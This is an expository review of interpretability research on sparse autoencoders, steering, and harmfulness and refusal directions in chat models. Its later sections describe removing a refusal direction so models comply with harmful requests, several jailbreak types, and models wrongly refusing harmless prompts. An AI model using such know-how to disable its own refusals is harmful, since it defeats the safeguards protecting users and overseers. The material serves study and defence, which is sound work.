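If a sparse autoencoder found the concepts a model really uses, training it again from different random weights should give the same latents, apart from their order. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the same data in the same order. They then paired each latent in one with a different latent in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length one.)

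The autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training raised the fraction somewhat.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its closest match in the second autoencoder, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have discovered the first latent. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima, and conclude that an autoencoder divides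 up activations in a useful way but does not give a definitive list of the model's features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and, for each latent in one of them, counted how many of the others contained a similar decoder direction. This is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's because it doesn't compare encoders. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the runs. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%.

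The latents that rarely recurred also contributed less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and were more often about parts of words, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. These results are reassuring for getting a general picture of the model, but less so for safety work, because a latent for a rare and dangerous kind of request would also have little effect on average performance over ordinary text.

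Their main finding is that the subspace spanned by the unstable latents stayed much the same from run to run, although the individual directions changed. An artificial model with 100 features in 32 dimensions suggests how this can happen. In that model, 20 of the features lay in a common plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. With so many directions in a plane, different sets of latents can rebuild the activations about equally well, and which set training finds depends on the random seed. This is a version of the rotation problem from the identifiability results, confined to part of the space.

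Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this need not explain every unstable latent in a real model. The subspace is also large. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents in GPT-2 cover about 60% of the available dimensions, so we learn little about what a latent represents from knowing that it lies in that subspace. For a particular concept, we would want a much smaller subspace that recurs.

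Stability also depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality and is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect.

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
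| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older L1 design is the most stable but reconstructs activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between runs with L1 training. But runs can agree on incorrect latents. Chanin and colleagues used an L1 penalty in their artificial model, where absorption lowers the loss, so we should expect every run to show absorption.

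Gerasimov and colleagues also collected latents from many runs, kept those that recurred most often, and used them to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary TopK autoencoder and reconstructed activations almost as well. The method requires many training runs and, by construction, favours latents that all the runs share.

More training data makes latents more stable, up to a point. In the TopK experiments on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. By 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, but the latents were not. For a BatchTopK autoencoder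 on Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared latent at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. With a ReLU autoencoder, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

The weaker matches can be misleading. In one pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its counterpart in the larger run responded to mathematical expressions and code. The comparisons may also overstate how well latents match between runs that start from different random weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

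Ghosh and colleagues also prove that with enough data, two training runs will produce matching latents, but the theorem assumes that the best solution is unique and that training finds it. If several sets of latents fit equally well, as in the artificial plane, more tokens won't determine which set is right.

### Good labels for random networks

Sparse autoencoders have too many latents for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes each latent's label from text on which it is active. A test then checks whether the label predicts where the latent is active in other text. A high score may not mean that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

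Heap and colleagues checked this by applying the procedure to models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained TopK autoencoders on the activations. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. To test each description, they gave Llama text with certain tokens highlighted and had it judge whether the highlights matched the description.

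The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but random versions of the smaller models scored lower than the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, and some tokens are rare, so an autoencoder can find a latent for one particular word. The label "active on the word 'however'" would then be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers could create or strengthen sparse structure themselves, but do not settle the question.

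Latents differ between trained and random networks. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, they still mostly responded to only one token or a few. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability test on a random GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, even though the labels could still score well. The random baseline therefore does not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, but a good label score for "harmful request" needs to be compared with a random network, and we need to check that the latent doesn't simply respond to a handful of words.

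### When recovery is guaranteed

Two theoretical papers from 2025 examine when a sparse autoencoder would find the true features. Cui and colleagues assume that the activation is a linear mixture of features, each active independently with the same small probability, and that the directions of different features are either perpendicular or point partly away from each other, like the three arrows at 120 degrees. They prove that, as this probability approaches zero, the best autoencoder has the true directions in both its encoder and its decoder and recovers the features exactly. If it has as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

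The proof relies on the first row of the table of readings. When features are extremely rare, almost every activation that contains any of them contains only one, and a feature that is active alone has no interference. Interference depends on how many features are active together, not just on how rare each one is. If three features are each active on 1% of tokens, only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. With 10,000 features at the same 1%, the average token has 100 active features.

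Researchers usually let dozens of latents be active on each token, between 32 and 160 in most of the experiments described here. If the true number of active features is close to that, language models are far from meeting the theorem's condition. The resulting problems may still be limited, because features with perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, however many are active.

Cui and colleagues show that when features do interfere, the autoencoder can reach the lowest possible loss and still return the wrong values. In one of their examples, the first feature lies along the horizontal axis, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the vertical axis. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the autoencoder recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature therefore appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. Training cannot correct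 this because the loss compares activations and does not include the true strengths.

They propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that many features share, and report that this makes latents easier to interpret. Their analysis leaves out the bias terms and the L1 penalty, so it doesn't describe every autoencoder in use. It also treats features as independent, which rules out the hierarchies that cause absorption.

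Chen and colleagues study both the training procedure and its best possible result. They model the data as a sparse, non-negative mixture of features, and acknowledge that one set of activations can have several such explanations. They therefore state conditions under which the features are identifiable. Their new training algorithm adjusts each latent's bias, which acts as a threshold, so that the latent is active sometimes but not too often. They prove that the algorithm recovers every feature when the data come from their model and meet further conditions, and describe this as the first such guarantee for a sparse autoencoder training method.

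A version of the method also reconstructed the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model well, and its latents were more consistent across runs than TopK's. This consistency is useful, but the proof applies only to data from the assumed model, and nobody can yet check whether a language model's activations meet that assumption.

### Wider autoencoders and toxic text

Splitting has already caused problems in at least one safety application. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B produce less toxic text. They ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through each autoencoder, picked the latents active on the most tokens, and discarded any whose labels looked irrelevant, which left three to eight latents per layer. They then steered the model by subtracting a latent's direction from every activation,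 and used an automatic detector to measure the toxicity of its continuations of 1,199 difficult prompts.

On Gemma, steering with the best single latent at the highest strength reduced the average toxicity score to 0.11, the lowest of any method compared, and the text stayed about as fluent as before. On GPT-2, stronger steering brought toxicity almost to zero but made nearly all of the text incoherent, so the detector had little meaningful language to score.

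Goyal and colleagues compared autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma. Steering with the larger one left the toxicity score 0.062 higher on average than steering with the smaller one. They found that the toxic latents had split into several more specific ones in the larger autoencoder, so subtracting any one of them removed only part of the concept. When they subtracted the sum of the toxic latents' directions instead, the gap shrank to 0.01, with no loss of fluency.

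The improvement fits Goyal and colleagues' explanation, but the sum may also have worked because the push was stronger. Four perpendicular directions of length one add up to a direction of length two, and they scaled the sum by the average strength for a single latent. If the latents were close to perpendicular, the combined push was larger than any single one. Comparing the sum with the single latents at equal length would show how much of the gain came from recombining the parts of the concept. The study covers only two small models, two layers in each, and toxicity in the sense of crude or insulting English.

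## What it takes for a dimension to represent a concept

Goyal and colleagues looked for toxic latents among those that were active on profane terms. Much of the work on safety-relevant dimensions begins with the same inference, that a dimension represents a concept if its value is high when the concept is present. This is a reasonable first guess, but representing a concept takes much more than that.

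A dimension that is high on every harmful request may also be high on "how to kill the lights in my room?". Its value therefore has to stay low on near misses, which are cases that resemble the concept but lack it. The model may also compute the value and never use it, or changing the value may affect the model's behaviour only because some other concept changes with it. If someone labels a dimension by looking at its strongest examples, the label will fit those examples whatever the dimension represents, so it also has to predict the dimension's values on new cases.

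### Information, use and error

Philosophers distinguish carrying information about something from representing it. In an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), tree rings carry information about a tree's age but don't belong to any system that keeps track of it. Statistical dependence also gives no way to say that a state is mistaken. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prisms that shift the view, who at first reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person's internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so measuring that information can't reveal the error.

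Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to be wrong about the property.

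Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Each of them has a test.

We can test whether activations contain information about a property by training a probe to predict the property from them, then evaluating it on examples outside its training set. The probe's average loss on those examples also gives a lower bound on the amount of information. If half of the inputs have the property, there is one bit of uncertainty about it, so an average loss of 0.3 bits means the activations contain at least 0.7 bits of information about the property.

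To test whether a model uses information about a property, we change an activation so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give about the same readings as before. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Without information about singular and plural, it should give each word about 50%. If it instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output might be worse, but the model would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

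Keeping everything else fixed is the hard part, because nobody can list every other property. Harding suggests training probes for the properties that appear in rival explanations and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. If two properties are so closely tied that no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

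We can test for misrepresentation by starting from the model's mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We can change the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while holding the other properties fixed. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the result supports the researcher's explanation.

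We can apply the same test to the lights question. Suppose a model refuses to answer because its activations misrepresent the question as harmful. Correcting the harm reading should then produce an answer. But lowering the model's readiness to refuse would also produce an answer, so we have to hold the refusal reading fixed at the layer where we intervene. Otherwise, the result supports both explanations equally.

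Not everyone accepts the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has similar conditions for information and use but omits misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises a deeper worry about whose standard determines that an internal state is wrong. A language model that predicts the next token well may be making no mistake by its own standard, even if its text is false. Harding avoids this problem by fixing the task in advance and defining errors relative to it. This seems good enough for a safety monitor, because people have already decided which requests the model should refuse. But the claim that "the model misrepresents this request as harmful" is then about our task and may not be about the model's own goals.

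### Three ways to label a latent

Harding's tests assume that we know which property to test for, but a latent in a sparse autoencoder starts without a label. There are three common ways to label it.

Most labels describe the inputs on which the latent is most active. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites earlier findings that such descriptions cover inputs on which the latent is inactive and miss inputs on which it is active. On average, the descriptions also have a weak negative correlation with the latent's causal role.

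We can also label a latent by the tokens it promotes. To find them, we apply the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores to the latent's decoder direction, and take the highest-scoring tokens as the label. This method, called the logit lens, skips the layers between the latent and the output, so it is only an approximation, and often a poor one in early layers.

The remaining method is to amplify the latent while the model writes and describe how the text changes. It is the only one of the three that intervenes on the model.

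The three methods can give different labels for the same latent, as these examples from the Gemma 2 models show.

| Latent | Tokens that activate it | Tokens it promotes | Text under strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | Mostly forms of "primary" | Forms of "primary" | Repeats "school" |
| Layer 18 | Mostly forms of "contact" | Forms of "contact", with "lenses" further down | Repeats "lenses" |
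| Layer 22 | None of the tokens it promotes | Forms of "hair" | Repeats "hair" |

A language model predicts what comes next, so a latent that detects "contact" may help produce "lenses". The autoencoder's encoder also determines which inputs activate a latent, while its decoder determines what the latent adds to the activation, and training does not require both to match the same English word. At moderate strength, the "hair" latent produced fluent sentences about a girl with messy hair, while the "primary" latent had no visible effect until the text broke down.

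Arad and colleagues measured the difference with two scores. For the input score, they found the token that most strongly activated the latent in each of up to 100 sentences. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20 tokens the latent promotes most. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified the latent. They then took the best-ranked of the 20 promoted tokens and calculated

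(1 − r/V) × p

where r is its rank among the model's predictions, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is the increase in this value over the unsteered model.

One study scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third had the opposite pattern. In the layers between, both scores were low. A few latents scored high on both, but most were good at either detecting a word or producing it.

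Both scores depend on a list of tokens, which limits what we can learn from them about a concept like harm. A latent for harm might work by making the model refuse, and refusals can begin with ordinary words, so the latent could have a low output score and still matter a great deal. Arad and colleagues suggest that latents in the middle layers may have intermediate roles, and a harm latent could easily be one of them.

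A dimension can even have the opposite effect from the one its correlations suggest. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines directions with unusually large coefficients, which estimate how a direction relates to an output. The coefficient and the measured effect of steering had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, and the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. Anyone who used these coefficients to choose a latent for reducing some behaviour could increase it instead.

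### Four concepts and their side effects

Arad and colleagues steered one latent at a time and looked for its own tokens. Mueller and colleagues also measured what happened to other concepts. Ordinary text has no complete list of concepts, so they generated sentences from a grammar, a set of rules for filling templates with words. Every sentence had labels for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive
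- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. The researchers could make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, as correlated as they liked by repeating some combinations more often.

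They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations. These included ReLU and TopK autoencoders, the shift autoencoders that Joshi and colleagues designed for pairs of inputs, and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged. For comparison, they used public autoencoders trained on ordinary text and a logistic regression probe for each value.

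The probes matched the concepts best until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the autoencoders, the shift and TopK designs did best overall. The autoencoders had high disentanglement but low completeness. Their informativeness and explicitness were also high, so a simple probe could recover every concept. It generally took about ten latents to predict a concept as well as possible.

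Mueller and colleagues predicted from these scores that steering would be selective. If a concept is spread over ten latents, steering one of them might have too little effect, but it should not disturb the other concepts.

To test this, they chose the latent most correlated with each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added back whatever part of the original activation the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so that its errors would not affect the result. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. If Δᵢ is the change for the target value, the latent's selectivity is

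selectivity = |Δᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼ|

The sum covers the values of the other three concepts. It excludes other values of the target's own concept, because a sentence that becomes more scientific should become less like news. The score has no upper limit, and a score of 1 means the unintended changes add up to as much as the intended one.

For a latent that targets science, the side effects are measured on seven other values: two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. Suppose steering changes the log-odds of science by 2 and those of each other value by 0.5. The selectivity is then 2/(7 × 0.5), or about 0.57. If each side effect were only 0.1, it would be 2/(7 × 0.1), or about 2.9.

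The table gives the mean selectivity for three designs, with the highest score for any single latent in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
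| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The prediction was wrong. Steering raised the target, but the side effects were large, with mean selectivity between 0.25 and 0.84. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. How bad this is depends on how they are spread. If they were spread evenly over seven values, each would be about 57% as large as the intended change, compared with about 17% at 0.84. Stronger correlations in the training data don't seem to be the main cause, since mean selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons when the correlation went from 0.1 to 0.9.

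Mueller and colleagues also checked whether the latents interfere with one another. They steered two at once, measured the change in a concept, and compared it with the sum of the changes from steering each latent separately. The measured change matched the sum almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

Two latents can have additive effects without each controlling a separate concept. Suppose steering a science latent raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 4, while steering a sentiment latent raises them by 1 and 3. Steering both raises them by 3 and 7, exactly the sum, even though the science latent affects sentiment twice as much as science. Any linear system is additive in this way. If a matrix M maps changes in the latents to their effects, then M(a + b) = Ma + Mb for any changes a and b, whatever numbers M contains. Selectivity requires the numbers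 in M that link each latent to other concepts to be close to zero.

Additivity does make side effects predictable, which could help us cancel them. If the effects in this example also scale with the size of the push, we can steer the science latent at three times the original strength and the sentiment latent at minus four times. Science then changes by 6 − 4 = 2 and sentiment by 12 − 12 = 0. This only works for side effects that someone has measured, and real text will always involve concepts that nobody thought to measure.

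The experiment was limited to simple sentences, four concepts, and two small models. The researchers measured the effects with probes instead of reading the models' output, and the probes may be less reliable on the activations that such strong steering produces. They also chose latents by correlation, which tends to find the ones that detect a concept. Different latents, or a combination of several, might be more selective. But choosing the most correlated latent is common practice, and a high disentanglement score did not make that latent safe to steer.

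### Comparison with simpler directions

Imperfect labelled latents could still be better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. The concepts came from the automatic labels of public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. For each concept, supervised methods received 144 training examples, half with the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, and half without it.

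The detection test included near misses, which used a related word in a different sense. For a concept like "river banks", a near miss could be a passage about a bank that lends money. In the steering test, the models answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

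Scores are averaged over the four layers. Detection scores have a chance level of 0.5 and a maximum of 1, and steering scores have a maximum of 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
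| Latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Labelled latents were far behind the difference in means on detection and somewhat behind it on steering. The labels were partly responsible for the weak detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used the training examples to choose a latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so another latent usually fitted the label much better than the one it was assigned to. Steering did not improve. The linear probe was also better at detection than at steering, since it was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the latents.

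A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the detection test, close to the best methods, even though the test included near misses. Language models tend to use predictable vocabulary when they write about a concept, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a direction tracks the concept rather than the words that go with it.

Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents for steering. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and discarded latents with an output score below 0.1. Compared with their own unfiltered results, this raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. Filtering also removed concepts from the test, but the supervised methods were still scored on all 500, so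 the comparison somewhat favors the autoencoders.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead took their labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and found the tag that this share predicted best. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each site. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

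Removing the filter on output scores made only a modest difference, so most of the gain seems to have come from better labels and a better choice of latents. This is surprising because Wu and colleagues found that better detection did not lead to better steering. The concepts may also have been easier, since popular topics have simple names and prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that easier labels would not fully explain why latents also nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept alone.

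Later work supports parts of both positions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that correlation with a behaviour is not the best basis for choosing latents to steer with. It also finds that latents with directions similar to a probe's are about equally effective for steering, as we might expect if one concept has split into several latents. Supervised methods have also improved. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on AxBench's 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, and a smaller trained component called a shift adapter scored 0.867. Wu and colleagues had measured about 0.64 for LoRA on the same model. The setups differ, but the supervised score that latents have to match is now higher.

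### Labels as leads

Supervised methods require someone to know the concept in advance, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An autoencoder provides thousands of latents with rough labels, and when a model behaves strangely, an auditor can look for any that are unexpectedly active. Even a partly wrong label could point to something worth testing. The auditor can then collect examples, train a supervised direction on them, and stop relying on the latent.

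Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes steering less useful in a product. In research, though, if steering a latent has the effect expected from its label, the label is less likely to be an artifact of the dataset used to find it.

This is a good defence of using autoencoders to find hypotheses, because a false lead wastes some time but testing can expose it. It is a much weaker defence of using them to show that a model is safe. A concept may have no latent in a particular autoencoder, since different training runs can find different latents, and a general latent may be inactive on exactly the cases that matter. Automatic labels also tend to describe particular words and miss abstract concepts, as Wu and colleagues note, so an auditor who searches the labels for "deception" and finds nothing has learned very little.

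### Tests for a harm dimension

A dimension that represents harm should pass the following tests.

| Test | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | The label predicts its values on kinds of request that nobody used to find it | It works only on data like the original examples |
| Near misses | It is low for the lights question and high for the counterfeiting question | It follows violent words or topics |
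| Use | Removing it makes the model worse at treating harmful and harmless requests differently | Nothing changes, or all the model's text gets worse |
| Selectivity | Steering it changes how harmful the model takes a request to be, with little effect on topic, tone or fluency | It affects many concepts, or does no more than a random push of equal length |
| Correction | Setting it to the right value fixes some of the model's mistakes about harm | The mistakes remain, or correcting them causes new ones elsewhere |
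| Simple rivals | It does better than word counts, and at least as well as a difference-in-means direction | A word count does just as well |

Refusal makes the tests for use and selectivity harder to interpret. Raising a dimension that represents harm should cause more refusals, but raising one that only triggers refusal should also do so. To distinguish them, we need a behaviour that depends on harm but not on refusal, such as the model's answer when asked whether a request could hurt anyone.

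## Harmfulness and refusal as directions in a language model

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that governs refusal in chat models (recounted in *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They computed it by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean activation on harmful ones, both taken at the end of the prompt. Removing this direction from the models' activations made them stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

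One interpretation is that this direction represents harm, and that removing it makes the rest of the network process a harmful request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues cite several papers that assume this. The terminology is still unsettled. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses Arditi's method and calls the result a "harmfulness direction".

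The method can't settle the question by itself, because models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests in its examples and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. The difference in means therefore includes both harmfulness and refusal. To separate them, we need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues collected such exceptions for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these models' input, a few markers after each instruction show where the user's turn ends. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last marker. Activations at both positions can depend on the whole instruction, so either could represent harm. Refusal seems to depend on the markers, though, since the models' refusal rates for harmful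 instructions were 15 to 37 percentage points lower without them.

At each position, they computed the mean activation μ₁ for harmful requests that the model refused and the mean μ₂ for harmless requests that it accepted. They then gave each exception a score:

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

Here cos is cosine similarity, and a positive score means the activation h is more similar to the refused harmful requests. The two positions gave opposite results.

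| Exception | Last token of the instruction | Last marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore group mainly by harm at the first position and by refusal at the second. These patterns are averages, and in Llama 2 the refusal pattern appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of exception grouped by harm in all three models only at the last token of the instruction.

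The accepted harmful requests may have differed between the two positions, which could explain part of this contrast. The models refused almost everything in the two main sets of harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues took accepted examples for the last marker from a third set. Accepted examples were easier to find for the earlier position, because the models accept more requests when the markers are missing.

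A second analysis avoids most of this problem by scoring the same request at both positions. The harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had clearly low harm scores, and many of the harmful requests that it accepted still had positive scores.

### Opposite answers to one question

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, both as differences in means. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. For comparison, activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of accepted requests averaged −0.14.

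Both directions can make a model refuse. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer led the model to refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction led it to refuse 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals. An increase in refusals alone doesn't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or only triggers refusal.

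To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after the request and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the model read the request as more harmful should then lead to "Certainly", while a direction that only triggers refusal should favour "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2.

| Request | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
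|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harm | Shifts from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Away from harm | Shifts from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

If the refusal direction represented harm, the second and fourth rows would match the first and third. Moving a harmless request away from refusal also tended to produce "Certainly", as would be expected if the direction shifts the model between agreeing and declining, whatever the question. If the direction represented harm, this change would make the request seem even less harmful, and the answer should still be "No". The other two models gave similar results, although Llama 3 needed a differently worded question.

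The comparison has an important flaw, however. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the question and the markers. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 when added to the instruction alone. Some of the contrast may therefore come from where they intervened, since a direction added right up to the answer can make the word "No" more likely without changing anything earlier in the computation.

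Another of their experiments is better controlled because it doesn't compare interventions at different tokens. They took the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions and added each difference to the same tokens, before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the difference from the last token of the instruction had the largest effect on the answer. This is good evidence that the direction affects later judgments about harm.

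### A detector for harmful requests

If the harm reading stays high when a model wrongly complies, it could serve as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which averages the score s over all layers at the last token of the instruction and classifies the instruction as harmful if the average is positive. They computed the detector's two means from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

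They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text. The test used requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. These included successful jailbreaks that add a string of optimised tokens, rewrite the request persuasively, or place it inside a role-play template. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of Latent Guard, followed by that of Llama Guard 3.

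| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with added tokens | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, persuasive | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, in a template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, accepted without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

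Latent Guard did much better on persuasive requests but still missed between a quarter and more than half of them. In some of those cases, the harm reading was negative, so the jailbreak had affected more than refusal. With Qwen2, Latent Guard did far worse than Llama Guard 3 on templates.

The last row is the most relevant to the lights question. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately use words like "kill" and "strangle". Latent Guard classified 78.5% to 100% of them as harmless, so the harm reading doesn't simply track violent words.

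It performed much worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions detected 34.0% and 31.7% of unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version detected 72.7%, but recognised only 35.3% of the safe messages as safe.

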